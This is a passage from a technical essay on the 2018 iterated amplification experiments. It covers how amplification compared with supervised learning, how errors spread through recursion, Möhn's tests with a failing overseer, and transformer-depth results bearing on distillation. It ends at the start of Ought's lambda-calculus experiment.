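This rule works backwards from the target and considers every last step, whereas H works forwards and compares two first steps. The recursion therefore needs neither a policy nor exploration, and X would have to answer only one kind of question. However, it needs a list of all the vertices with an edge into t, which H's primitive questions do not provide. The number of subquestions also varies with the length of that list, while the 2018 transcripts have a fixed length. Vertices have two incoming edges on average, so listing them would often take no more work than H's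 two distance questions, but H's work would stay the same if every vertex had thousands of neighbours.

Evans and colleagues describe the 2018 tasks as splitting into smaller instances of the same problem. For shortest paths, this holds only along a shortest route. If the example graph also had an edge from t to c, computing the distance from s to t recursively would require the distance from s to c, which would require the distance from s to t. Conventional programs avoid this loop by working in rounds. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, for instance, starts with every unknown distance at infinity and repeatedly updates each one from the previous round's estimates.

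H's procedure for the first vertex would never finish if expanded recursively, because its first step is to ask the original question again. It works as a training rule only because X always gives some answer, however poor, and X's current answers take the place of the previous round's estimates.

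## How amplification compared with supervised learning

Christiano and colleagues trained X on each task in two ways, once using the amplified system's answers as targets and once using ground-truth labels. They compared how accuracy rose during training to find out how much X loses by learning from targets built on its own answers.

Amplification solved the tasks "with at worst a modest slowdown". It needed somewhat more training steps than supervised learning, but the paper presents the results as learning curves and gives no number for the difference on any task. OpenAI described amplification as competitive on all five tasks and said the goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to surpass it. Evans and colleagues likewise say the main result is that amplification came close to the supervised model, and none of these sources reports that it produced a better network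 than training on labels did.

Labels are a demanding standard because amplification can at best produce targets that match them, which would require H' to copy H perfectly and X to answer every subquestion correctly. In practice, a network trained on labels sees correct values of σ^50(x) from the start, whereas the amplified system mostly gives wrong ones until X has learned the lower powers. Near parity therefore means that X got through this early period fairly quickly, and that any errors remaining in the targets did little damage.

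### Small and large instances

Both methods started with small instances and raised the maximum size each time X matched 85% of its targets. Each context had the current maximum size with probability one half. Otherwise, its size came from a power law between 8 and the maximum, which kept small instances in the mixture. If each increase added one to the size, X had to pass the 85% threshold 56 times to get from 8 to 64.

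Subquestions are always about the same instance as the original question. When the question is about a graph with 64 vertices, X's answers about smaller graphs therefore do not contribute to its targets. Smaller graphs help X only as practice, which the supervised network also gets.

However, the 85% rule can slow amplification. Suppose X already answers every question correctly, but H' makes an unpredictable mistake on one question in five. X then matches only about 80% of its targets, so the size doesn't increase. An equally accurate supervised network would match all its labels and advance to the next size. Errors in the targets can therefore delay the curriculum even if X never learns them, which may explain part of the slowdown.

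The researchers compared the two methods on a held-out test set, scoring the networks' answers against the correct ones. One third of the examples had size 64, one third had size 8, and the rest were spread evenly between those sizes. If they had tested each network on the largest size it had reached, slower runs would have faced easier questions. The curves would also have had a sawtooth shape, because accuracy drops each time the size increases.

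Because each score averages over this mixture of sizes, it can hide weak performance on the largest instances. A network that mastered every size up to 36 and failed on everything larger would score about 50%. A score of 90% could mean 90% at every size, or perfect answers on the smaller instances and 70% at size 64. The average could also understate the gap between the two methods. If amplification trailed by six percentage points at size 64 and nowhere else, its curve would be only two points lower. A large hidden gap is unlikely, though, because Christiano and colleagues report that the graphs look essentially the same, with similar maximum accuracies, when they test on the largest instances reached so far.

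### Labels and oracle calls

According to the paper, supervised learning required tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed H's demonstrations instead. The researchers counted these oracle calls for each task, and the training batch sizes roughly indicate how many questions X saw in the meantime.

Each run lasted between 100,000 and 200,000 batches of 50 contexts, with as many questions about each context as it had facts. For permutation powering, with its 64 facts at full size, 100,000 batches would give at most

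100,000 × 50 × 64 = 320 million questions,

and 200,000 batches would give 640 million. But X trained on each pair of question and answer about ten times before the system discarded it, so at most 32 to 64 million of the pairs were new.

| Task | Questions per context at full size | Questions in training, at most | New pairs, at most | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | 64 | 320–640 million | 32–64 million | 7,000 |
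| Assignments | 128 | 640–1,280 million | 64–128 million | 6,000 |
| Union find | 64 | 320–640 million | 32–64 million | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 128 | 640–1,280 million | 64–128 million | 24,000 |
| Wildcard sums | 64 | 320–640 million | 32–64 million | 10,000 |

The true numbers are lower because many of the contexts were small. A permutation of eight elements has only eight facts, so a batch of such permutations had 400 questions instead of 3,200. The assignment task also repeats questions, since a full-size context comes with 128 questions about only 64 variables. The bounds are still consistent with the paper's figure of tens of millions of examples, if the supervised runs were about as long and reused examples about as often.

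Even if supervised learning had needed only ten million labels, it would have used more than 400 labels for every oracle call on shortest paths and more than 1,600 for every call on assignments. The paper does not specify whether a call means one decision by H or the whole record of how H answered a question. Answering one question takes between three and ten calls to H', so if a call means the whole record, the number of decisions could be up to ten times higher. For shortest paths that would be 240,000, still far below ten million.

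The two graph tasks used the most oracle calls, probably because H' had to imitate procedures with more steps and conditions. These figures are totals over whole training runs, and the paper does not report how accuracy changes when H answers fewer questions, so we can't tell how few calls would have been enough.

Besides H's demonstrations, the amplified system also received correct answers to primitive questions, which it looked up. In permutation powering, a question with exponent 2 takes two look-ups and one with exponent 3 takes three. Any other question takes one look-up if the exponent is odd and none if it is even. The average over the exponents used in training is 0.9 look-ups per question. Over a whole run, the system therefore needed up to tens of millions of these answers, which is about the number of labels the supervised network needed.

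These answers take almost no effort to produce here, because a program can read them directly from the context. They would take more effort in OpenAI's network-security example, where people would have to judge some log lines and a model trained on their judgments would handle the rest.

Christiano and colleagues expect that learning to split questions will remain much easier than learning complex behaviour directly, since splitting a question with X's help is strictly easier than answering it without help. This is true in the sense that anyone who could answer alone could ignore X. How much easier it is depends on the task, and a rule such as halving an exponent is about as easy to imitate as a splitting rule can be. Christiano and colleagues themselves expect realistic tasks to require far more oracle calls.

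### Twice the computation

Amplification took about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. The extra computation went into producing the targets, because the amplified system called both X and H' three to ten times to answer one question. X then trained on each answer about ten times, so Christiano and colleagues estimate that producing a question-answer pair took about as long as all the training on it.

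Reusing the pairs reduced the time spent producing targets. If X had trained on each pair only once, producing the targets would have taken about ten times as long as training on them, making the total about eleven times as long as training alone. But reused targets go out of date. By the time X sees an answer for the tenth time, the amplified system might already give a better one.

A separate worker generated the targets in parallel, so the extra computation required more hardware but did not make training take longer. Generating targets roughly doubles the computation per training step, and amplification also needs more steps. If it needed 20% more, for instance, it would use about 2.4 times as much computation in total. In this comparison, a known algorithm computes the labels for supervised learning at little expense. If experts had to write tens of millions of answers by hand, doubling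 the computation would add little to the expense of supervision.

### Settings chosen with labels

The researchers used supervised trials to choose the learning rate and the normalisation layer. If this affected the comparison, it probably favoured supervised learning, since settings that suit fixed, correct targets may not be the best for targets that change as X improves. The researchers did make one adjustment specifically for amplification, which was to use a running average of X inside the amplified system.

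The use of supervised trials to choose settings matters more for anyone who wants to apply the method where no labels exist. They could not run such trials on the task itself and would have to take their settings from a similar task with known answers. They would also find it harder to notice bad settings, because they would have no labels to check X against.

Training a separate network for each problem favours neither method, but it means that parity between them was shown only for networks that each handle one problem. A general assistant would have to answer many kinds of subquestion with a single network, and improving on one kind could make it worse at another. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed experiments in which one model learns a wide range of decompositions.

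### Missing comparisons

The paper mentions no repeated runs with different random starting weights. Two runs of the same method can differ by chance, so a small gap between two curves is weak evidence about which method learns faster. The evidence that amplification can work at all is much stronger, because it succeeded on five tasks with different splitting rules. But it could still fail fairly often. If one run in five failed by chance, five single runs would all succeed about a third of the time. The researchers were concerned about instability and used the running average to reduce it.

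They also report no tests on instances larger than 64. Their two-letter names did not allow larger ones, but they could have stopped the curriculum at size 48 and tested at 64. Such a test would help to show whether X had learned a general procedure or one that works only at the sizes it trained on. OpenAI wrote that amplification learns "the direct algorithm", which suggests a general procedure. Accuracy can fall substantially outside the training range. Evans and colleagues cite a transformer that answered 76% of school mathematics questions correctly within the range of its training data, but only 50% when the quantities went beyond it. Two networks with the same accuracy up to size 64 could also differ on larger instances.

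There was also no run that used H itself throughout instead of its imitator H'. This would have been easy, since H was a program. The slowdown has at least two possible sources: mistakes by H' and wrong subanswers from X. A run with H would remove the first and show how much of the slowdown remained. It could not overturn the main result, because amplification came close to supervised learning even when H' split the questions.

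The comparison with fully supervised learning shows that amplification is sufficient to learn these tasks from easy cases and a splitting rule, but not that it is necessary. The researchers could have tested whether X needs amplification for the harder questions by training a network on correct answers to the easiest questions alone, but they did not. In permutation powering, those questions have exponents 2 and 3. If such a network could also compute σ^50(x), repeatedly building up harder targets would be unnecessary. This seems unlikely, since the network would have seen almost nothing of how larger exponents work.

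X's targets drew on H's splitting rule, which the supervised network never saw, so OpenAI's description of amplification as using less information than supervised learning also needs qualifying. Evans and colleagues suggested a fairer baseline for their own proposed experiments in mathematics, a model trained to produce both the decomposition and the answer. A supervised network trained this way on H's demonstrations might learn faster than one that saw only labels, which would make it harder for amplification to match.

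Other researchers can run these comparisons because Christiano published the code. The post *usable implementation of ida available* announced a modified version with more documentation that runs "almost out of the box".

### Why labels belong in a first test

Iterated amplification is meant to train models where labels are unavailable, but testing it where they are plentiful allows a comparison with supervised learning, which makes failures easier to interpret. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplying large integers, which a small network cannot learn to do in one pass even from correct examples. Amplification would fail there too, whether or not its targets were good. They add that amplification generally makes learning harder, because the model trains on its own answers. The supervised runs showed that the network could learn all five tasks, so if amplification had failed on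 one of them, the researchers would have had good reason to attribute the failure to its targets.

Labels also expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. For instance, if H never tried random neighbours in the shortest-path task, X could pass the 85% mark at every size while giving distances that are too long, and only comparing them with the true distances would reveal this.

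## How errors spread, and what a faulty overseer does

Christiano and colleagues also used the withheld labels to measure how errors spread through the recursion. For permutation powering, they plotted the accuracy of X and of the amplified system at each of the five recursion depths, from squares and cubes at depth 1 to powers between 32 and 63 at depth 5.

### Each depth waits for the one below

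At depth 1, where H' needs only look-ups, the amplified system quickly reaches perfect accuracy, and X follows. The same order repeats at each greater depth.

At every depth, X is less accurate than the amplified system, which the paper attributes to X learning by imitating that system. The amplified system at depth d + 1 is slightly less accurate than X at depth d, because it needs several correct answers from X to produce one correct answer of its own.

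In permutation powering, a correct target requires two correct answers from X. If the first is wrong, a correct second answer still gives a wrong target, because a permutation never sends two elements to the same place. If errors are independent, an X that gets 30% of depth-1 questions right gives correct targets for only 9% of depth-2 questions. At 71% accuracy, about half the targets are correct, and at 95%, about nine in ten are. X therefore has few correct targets to learn from at one depth until it is fairly accurate at the depth below.

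The curves show accuracy on the largest permutations that training has reached so far. They have a sawtooth shape because accuracy drops each time the size increases and the test gets harder. The drops do not mean that X has become worse at the task. If the size rose in steps of one, they are on average no more than 1,800 to 3,600 batches apart.

### Averaging the weights of X

While X is learning from correct targets at depth 1, it is also training on mostly wrong targets at the other four depths, which make up 80% of its questions. Training on wrong targets for σ^50 changes the same network weights that X uses to answer σ^3, so it can disturb answers X had already learned, even though the σ^50 targets are never used to compute the σ^3 targets. The next targets would then include these temporary mistakes.

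This is presumably why it helped to generate targets with a running average of X over about 1,000 batches, a technique called Polyak averaging. In its common form, the update after each batch would be

average weights ← 0.999 × average weights + 0.001 × current weights.

Averaging protects against mistakes that X makes for only a few batches, since these hardly affect the average, but not against mistakes that X makes consistently for thousands of batches.

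Christiano and colleagues compare the averaged X to the target network in Q-learning, a separate copy of the network that changes more slowly. The copy supplies the training targets so that they don't follow every recent fluctuation in the network being trained.

Averaging delays learning because each improvement in X reaches the amplified system late. Correct answers have to pass through X at four depths before they reach the targets at depth 5. If each pass adds about 1,000 batches, the total delay is about 4,000 batches, or 2% to 4% of a run of 100,000 to 200,000. This fits the paper's remark that averaging does not materially slow down learning.

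### How quickly errors could build up

A small calculation shows why even a low error rate could matter. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from the experiments. Suppose that each question needs two correct subanswers, that errors are independent, and that H' makes no mistakes of its own. Let p be the accuracy of X at one depth. The amplified system then has accuracy p² at the next depth, and an error rate of 1 − p². If a share r of those errors remains after distillation, the error rate of X at that depth is

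r(1 − p²).

The table starts with an X that is 99% accurate at depth 1.

| Recursion depth | X copies every error (r = 1) | Distillation removes a quarter (r = 0.75) | Distillation removes half (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 92.3% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 95.1% | 99.0% |

If each answer needs two subanswers and X copies every error, a correct answer at depth 5 depends on 16 correct answers at depth 1. If each of those has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all 16 are correct is 0.99^16, or about 0.85. Each added level roughly doubles a small error rate, so distillation has to remove half of the errors to keep accuracy steady. With three subanswers, it would have to remove two thirds.

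The decline may be less steep than the assumption of independence implies. Both subquestions concern the same permutation and the same exponent, so X may tend to get both right or both wrong. If X got every question about one permutation in a hundred wrong and made no other mistakes, its accuracy would be 99% at every depth, even with r = 1.

The 2018 curves seem to show a worse case than any column of the table. If X is always less accurate than the amplified system, distillation adds errors instead of removing them. Yet amplification still came close to supervised learning, which would be unlikely if large errors had remained at the deeper levels. The error rate at depth 1 probably fell below 1%, since the targets there are correct and X can keep improving throughout training. To reach 99% accuracy at depth 5 by exact copying, X would have to answer 99.94% of depth-1 questions correctly,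 which is demanding but possible for a task this simple.

An overseer that keeps making mistakes would be harder to cope with. Suppose H fails on 1% of splits, no matter how well X answers. A question at depth 5 involves 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 splits. If X copied every resulting error, its accuracy at depth 5 would be 0.99^31, or about 73%, and further training would not raise it.

### Möhn's experiments with a failing overseer

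Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan who posted as rmoehn, tested what happens when the overseer fails on purpose. He wanted to know under what conditions amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and whether it always needs a separate procedure to make the system more reliable. This question is the second-to-last entry in his list *Twenty-three AI alignment research project definitions*. He worked on it from June 2019 to February 2020 with funding from Christiano.

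Möhn started from William Saunders's adaptation of the 2018 code and, among other changes, added a way to inject overseer errors, as he explained in *usable implementation of ida available*. He trained a tiny model on easy versions of permutation powering. It reached nearly 100% accuracy in about 4,000 steps, which took roughly 25 minutes on an ordinary processor. The small scale let him understand the code and fix mistakes quickly, though he acknowledged that it didn't yield many insights.

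Möhn found it encouraging that X learned to be more reliable than its overseer. He used "overseer" to mean the whole amplified system, including H' and the copies of X it consults, not just H. He called the agent XPA, presumably for the Polyak-averaged version of X. His posted summary gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was or how often an overseer can fail before X stops improving on it.

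Möhn wrote that his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code and its learning behaviour or were useless because of his own mistakes and misunderstandings. He still thought it was useful to find those mistakes before running more expensive experiments. One positive result from a tiny model is weak evidence about larger systems, but it shows that distillation can remove errors, which one would not expect from the 2018 curves alone.

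### Why X can become more reliable than its teacher

The 2018 paper states that X always has lower accuracy than the amplified system, but Möhn found the opposite for reliability. The two findings are compatible if they involve different kinds of errors.

Suppose the overseer fails at random on 10% of questions and X otherwise has everything it needs to learn the task. Because the failures are random, X cannot learn to predict them, but it can learn the rule behind the other 90% of the targets. X then answers every question correctly, while the amplified system still fails on 10% because the overseer makes new mistakes each time it runs.

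Correct targets influence X more than wrong ones because they all push the weights towards the same rule, whereas random mistakes push them in different directions and largely cancel out. This happens across many similar questions, since X rarely sees the same large permutation twice. X could also memorise individual wrong targets, but the 2018 system discarded each question-answer pair after about ten uses, which left little opportunity for that.

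X benefits from the vote only if it gives its most probable answer. If X instead sampled answers from its learned probabilities, it would reproduce the overseer's 10% failure rate. The shortest-path procedure needs some of this randomness, but on a task with a single correct answer, the randomness only adds errors.

How many failures X can tolerate depends on how varied the wrong answers are. If a failing overseer picks one of 64 elements at random, each wrong answer is rare, and the correct one remains the most common target even when the overseer fails more than half the time. But if every failure produces the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the most common target as soon as failures outnumber successes. Random failures slow learning and can stall the curriculum well before they outnumber successes.

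The hand-written H used in 2018 had no deliberate random failures for X to filter out. The errors came from H' and X, two networks that were still learning, and X lagged behind targets that kept improving. The comparison may also have involved different versions of X. The 2018 curves may show results from the latest weights, and averaged weights can give better answers.

### Mistakes that follow a rule

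X cannot average out a mistake that the overseer, H, makes the same way every time. Suppose H always omits the extra look-up for odd exponents and answers σ^(2k+1)(x) with σ^k(σ^k(x)). To compute σ^13, H applies σ^6 twice. X has learned to compute σ^6 by applying σ^3 twice, and σ^3 by two single look-ups, so the permutation is applied 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times instead of 13.

In general, X would learn to replace k with the largest power of two no greater than k. For the permutation with the cycle 1→3→6→2→5→8→7→4→1, it would answer 1 when asked for σ^13(1), although the correct answer is 8. Under the 2018 mixture of exponents, only about 19% of the questions have a power of two as the exponent. X would answer these correctly, and a few others by coincidence.

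Training would not reveal the problem, since X would match nearly all its targets. A better network would learn the wrong rule more accurately. If H instead forgot the look-up on a random fifth of questions with odd exponents, X could learn the correct rule, because four fifths of the targets for odd exponents would be correct as long as the subanswers were.

Random mistakes can also become systematic before they reach X. H' learns from relatively few demonstrations, so if some of them contain random mistakes, H' may learn these as part of the rule and repeat them on similar questions. X would then receive the same mistake repeatedly and learn it. With more demonstrations, H' would be more likely to filter out the random mistakes itself.

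### Rewards and repeated questions

*Announcing the Farlamp project* describes Möhn's plan to convert the system's code to train X by reinforcement learning, then introduce failures and study them. He never finished the conversion, and his experiments used the existing supervised version. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn explained that his funding had ended, two funds had rejected his applications, and he would return to software development.

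Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use reinforcement learning, with a reward function learned from the amplified system and X trained to maximise it. Random failures could do less harm in this setting. Suppose the overseer gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but randomly reverses its verdict 1% of the time. A correct answer then earns 0.99 on average and a wrong answer 0.01, so an X that maximises its average reward would still always choose the correct answer. But if the overseer consistently rewarded one particular wrong answer, X would learn to give it.

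Another remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several agents that usually behave well into a group that fails less often. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group of copies of himself in which each member behaves badly on one day in a million. He thinks the group as a whole could probably behave badly on only one day in a billion, because a large group of sufficiently reliable members is very unlikely to contain more than one bad member at a time.

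In permutation powering, H could ask three agents each subquestion and accept the majority answer. If each agent were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, with three times as many calls. But three copies of the same network that each give their most probable answer will always agree, so voting would not correct any errors.

Splitting the question in different ways gives H a more useful check. Since 13 is both 7 + 6 and 8 + 5, H could compute σ^13(1) as σ^6(σ^7(1)) and as σ^5(σ^8(1)). With an X that had learned from the overseer that forgot a look-up, H would get 1 by the first route and 5 by the second. H could detect the error from this disagreement, without any label, and answer "?". The check would miss an error that affects both routes equally. If H misread σ as the same wrong permutation in every look-up, both routes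 would lead to the same wrong element.

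## When one pass of a network can replace a tree of questions

Even flawless targets would not help X if it could not compute the answers in a single pass. X has a fixed number of layers and does about the same amount of work on every question, while the fully unrolled tree behind a target may contain anywhere from a few dozen questions to billions of billions. Whether distillation can work depends less on the size of the tree than on how many different questions it contains and how long its chains of dependent answers are.

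Unrolling σ^63(x), for example, takes 63 look-ups. But all the questions on one level of the tree are about the same power of σ, applied to one of 64 elements, so one table of 64 answers per level would be enough. A transformer can fill in such a table in one step because attention operates on all the elements at once.

### Repeated doubling

Suppose the network's representation of each element x holds σ^j(x). In one attention layer, x can attend to the element σ^j(x) and copy the value held there, which is σ^j(σ^j(x)) = σ^(2j)(x). A single layer can therefore double the exponent for every element.

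In the eight-element permutation 1→3→6→2→5→8→7→4→1, element 1 starts with the value 3, and element 3 starts with 6. In the first layer, element 1 attends to element 3 and copies the 6, which is σ^2(1). In the same layer, element 6 copies σ^2(6) = 5 from element 2. In the second layer, element 1 attends to element 6 and copies the 5, which is σ^4(1). The context supplies σ and each layer doubles the exponent, so five layers reach σ^32 and log2(64) = 6 layers reach σ^64, just beyond the largest exponent in the questions.

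The 2018 network had six layers for the context and three for the question. The context layers run before any question arrives, so their computation cannot depend on the exponent in the question. If they kept only σ, σ^2, σ^4, ..., σ^32, three question layers would not always be enough. For example, σ^63 would take six more look-ups, since 63 = 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1. Three look-ups would be enough for about 81% of the training questions.

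A slightly larger stock of powers covers all of them without any extra layers:

| Context layer | x attends to | Powers that x copies from there | Powers that x gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ(x) | σ | σ^2 |
| 2 | σ^2(x) | σ, σ^2 | σ^3, σ^4 |
| 3 | σ^4(x) | σ^4 | σ^8 |
| 4 | σ^8(x) | σ^4, σ^8 | σ^12, σ^16 |
| 5 | σ^16(x) | σ^16 | σ^32 |
| 6 | σ^32(x) | σ^16 | σ^48 |

Every exponent up to 63 can be written as 16a + 4b + c, where a, b and c are integers from 0 to 3. Each question layer can handle one of the three terms. For σ^63, the terms are 48, 12 and 3.

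Nine layers are therefore enough in principle. But nobody has reported inspecting what the 2018 network learned, so doubling is only a possible mechanism. The neat fit is not evidence that the network uses doubling, because Christiano and colleagues copied design choices from the original transformer where they could, and that model had six encoder layers.

A network that worked this way would start from σ and double its exponent before seeing the question, whereas H starts from the exponent in the question and halves it. Nine layers would still be enough if H removed one application at a time, because the number of layers X needs depends on the task, not on how H splits the question.

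Wildcard sums may need even less depth. A pattern can attend equally to all the strings that match it, which gives the average of their values. In a full-size table, the context lists all 64 strings, so a pattern with w wildcards matches 2^w of them, and multiplying the average by 2^w gives the sum. One attention layer could thus replace up to 64 look-ups.

### Layers as rounds of communication

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, compared transformers with a group of machines that each have a small memory and exchange messages in rounds. They proved that a transformer can reproduce the machines' computation with about one layer per round, and that the machines can reproduce each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. A transformer with few layers can therefore carry out a large computation if the machines could complete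 it in few rounds.

Sanford and colleagues studied a task in which the network makes k hops through a string. In the string baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a was followed by b, so one hop gives b. The b before that one was followed by c, so two hops give c. They constructed a transformer that solves the task in ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers with one attention head each, although the task seems to need k steps. For 63 hops, that is seven layers. But the proof allows the network to apply any function, however complicated, at a single position. It also fixes k in advance, whereas the exponent in permutation powering is part of the question.

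The team also trained transformers on strings of 100 letters, with between 0 and 16 hops. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn. Four-layer models did well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. In the attention patterns, the team found close matches to intermediate results of its construction. This is direct evidence that training can find such a shortcut, though on a different task from the 2018 ones.

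Sanford and colleagues also showed that narrow transformers need at least about log k layers if a well-known conjecture holds. The conjecture is that the machines need about log N rounds to distinguish one cycle of N points from two cycles of N/2 points. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) gives a similar conditional bound for a class of tasks equivalent to graph connectivity.

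These lower bounds do not apply to the 2018 network, because they concern tasks of growing size and networks whose width grows more slowly than the task. The 2018 network handled at most 64 elements and represented each item by 512 numbers. If its layers could apply any function at a single position, it could gather the whole context at one position and answer at once. Real layers cannot apply arbitrary functions, so depth still matters in practice.

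To measure how much depth matters, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, trained transformers to multiply out sequences of up to 1,024 permutations of five elements. They recorded the longest sequence that the best of several models handled with at least 95% accuracy. At a width of 512, models needed about 4.8 more layers each time this length doubled. With six layers, doubling the width increased the length by only about seven permutations.

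By their fitted curve, nine layers would handle about 36 permutations, fewer than the 63 applications in the 2018 task. But the permutations in their sequences can all differ, so a network has to combine many separate stretches of the sequence. The 2018 task applies a single permutation repeatedly, so a network can reuse one table.

### Trees that resist compression

Even a small problem can be hard to compress into one pass of a network. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplying two six-digit numbers, which a small feed-forward network cannot learn to do in one pass, although there are only 36 pairs of digits to multiply.

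Evans and colleagues also make the broader claim that no model can generally compress an exponential tree of calls into a single call. One pass performs a fixed number of operations. If the tree contains exponentially many different questions and all their answers matter, no small table can replace it.

An imperfect compression can still be useful. AlphaZero's network does not play perfect chess or Go, but Evans and colleagues consider its play impressive by human standards, and formidable when combined with search. Approximation errors are a bigger problem in iterated amplification, because X's answers are used to produce the targets for harder questions and there are no game results to correct them.

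The assignment task includes programs that should be very hard to compress. Let 1 stand for false and 2 for true, and let f(y, z) be 1 if both inputs are 2, and 2 otherwise. This is the logical operation NAND, which is enough to build any logic circuit. Asking for a variable's value is then the same as asking for a circuit's output, which is known as the circuit value problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal explain that transformers whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length cannot solve this problem in general unless NC = P. If NC = P, every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time also has a very fast parallel solution, which most computer scientists doubt. The result concerns circuits of unlimited size, so it does not prove that nine layers must fail on programs of 64 lines.

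The programs with the largest trees are not necessarily the hardest. When each line uses the previous variable twice, the tree is very large, but every line applies the same function, g(v) = f(v, v), to one of eight values. Repeated doubling can therefore compute any power of g with a table of eight entries.

Now suppose the program starts with eight constants, and each later line applies f to the line before it and the line eight places back. The state at any time is then eight values, with 8^8 (about 17 million) possible combinations. A table of these would be far too large, and there is no obvious way to avoid computing the 56 steps one by one.

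The random programs of 2018 were much shallower than this. Tracing back from the last line of a full-size program, with one of the two inputs chosen at random at each step, leads to a constant after about three applications of f on average. At most about 13% of programs have a chain of ten or more applications behind the last line. Christiano and colleagues did not report accuracy by chain length, which would have shown at what length nine layers stop being enough.

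### Easy examples and the need for a curriculum

A network that can represent a solution may not find it in training. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved results about both representation and training in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. In their task, the network applies k permutations of N elements, given in the input, one after another. Before each one, it also applies a hidden permutation, which is not in the input and has to be learned from examples. If k is a power of two, a transformer with log2 k + 1 layers and large enough vectors can represent the whole computation.

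Whether training finds this solution depends on the examples. If they all involve the full composition, the number of examples or the computing time needed grows exponentially with k. The proof applies to statistical query learners, which learn only from approximate averages over examples. This broadly describes gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. Learning is hard because partial solutions are uncorrelated with the final answer. A network that has worked out half of the composition scores no better than one that guesses, so training doesn't steer it towards the other half.

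Easier examples remove this obstacle. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn the task if it trains on compositions of length 1, then 2, then 4, and so on up to k, or on a mixture of all these lengths from the start. With the mixture, each layer receives no useful signal until the layer before it works, so the layers learn in order without a schedule.

Both proofs assume correct labels at every length, and the researchers set by hand the part of each attention layer that determines what it copies. The number of examples in the guarantee grows roughly as k^4 × N^6, and for N = 64 the N^6 factor alone is about 69 billion, so the guarantee is far from practical training. But the effect also appeared in a small experiment, where a standard transformer learned compositions of length 4 from 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4 mixed together, and failed when it trained on length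 4 alone.

The successful experiments on hops and permutation products also included easy cases. Sanford and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of hop counts. Merrill and Sabharwal gave the correct product at every position in a sequence, so each long example also included the answers to all the shorter products leading up to it.

In 2018, X trained on a mixture of exponents from the start, which resembles the mixed training of Wang and colleagues. Because the supervised network also saw easy exponents, its success does not show that it could have learned from the hardest questions alone. But the exponential lower bound does not directly apply to permutation powering, because the context contains the whole permutation and the network has no hidden permutations to discover.

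Wang and colleagues keep N fixed, so the theory also doesn't settle whether the gradual increase in instance size was necessary. The evidence for that schedule comes from practice, where Christiano and colleagues found that supervised learning needed it too.

The result on mixed training may partly explain why amplification was only slightly slower than supervised learning. In the idealised setting, the later layers learn nothing from hard examples until the earlier layers work, even if the labels are correct. Amplification supplies wrong answers to hard questions during this period, when correct ones would help little. In a real network, the wrong answers can still disturb what X has already learned.

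### Searching a graph in one pass

Doubling also works for paths. There is a path of at most 2j steps from a to b if some vertex c lies within j steps of a, and b lies within j steps of c. Merrill and Sabharwal used this to construct a transformer that determines whether one vertex can reach another in any graph with n vertices. It has 18 + 2⌈log2 n⌉ layers and uses n^3 blank input positions as working space. For 64 vertices, it needs 30 layers and 262,144 blank positions, while the 2018 experiment used nine layers and 128 facts. The construction finds only whether a path exists, not how long the shortest one is. It also does not show that a smaller network must fail, so it leaves open whether nine layers are enough for the shortest-path task.

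*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports on small transformers trained to search graphs. Each network received a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, and had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. This resembles H's question about the first vertex in the shortest-path task, except that any path to the goal counts.

Whether training succeeded depended on the search depths in the examples. On graphs of up to 41 vertices, a six-layer network became nearly perfect after training on 883 million examples in which the required search depth was evenly distributed. Training on ordinary random graphs, where deep searches are rare, produced a network that did poorly on deep searches.

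The researchers then reconstructed the successful network's computation and found that each vertex stored a set of vertices it could reach, and that each layer merged such sets, at most doubling the distance covered. This explained almost all the examples they checked, though the network did not always merge the largest sets available. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 or 14 steps but no more.

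The team trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 vertices, larger networks did not learn the task more reliably. Letting the network write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but the network still had difficulty with larger graphs. So even when a solution exists and training sometimes finds it, most attempts can still fail.

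The 2018 network learned shortest paths on graphs of 64 vertices, which seems to conflict with this. But it was much wider, with 512 numbers per item instead of 16, and it answered questions about distances as well as next steps. Its training also started with small graphs, and *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* mentions a curriculum as a possible remedy but does not test one. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

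The 2018 graphs were also random, so long routes were uncommon, and a network could have scored well overall while failing on most of them. Christiano and colleagues broke accuracy down by recursion depth, but only for permutation powering. A similar breakdown by distance on the graphs would show whether X had learned to search or only to find nearby targets.

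## Other experiments that build hard answers from easy ones

In the 2018 experiments, a splitting rule turned easy answers into harder ones, and X then learned to give the harder answers in one pass. Most related experiments use something close to only one of these two steps, which helps separate what each contributes.

In December 2018, Ought, a research organisation that studied how people could solve hard problems piece by piece, reported an experiment that used a splitting rule but no network. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, had written Affable, a program in which a person answers a question by asking subquestions. Affable records what the person does and repeats it automatically when the same situation recurs. Elkins wanted to verify that a finite number of human actions is enough to automate any computation.

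He used the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which every value is a function. The term λx.x is a function that returns its input, and λx.λy.x takes two inputs in turn and returns the first. Elkins asked what two terms evaluate to:

(λx.x)(λy.y)

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)

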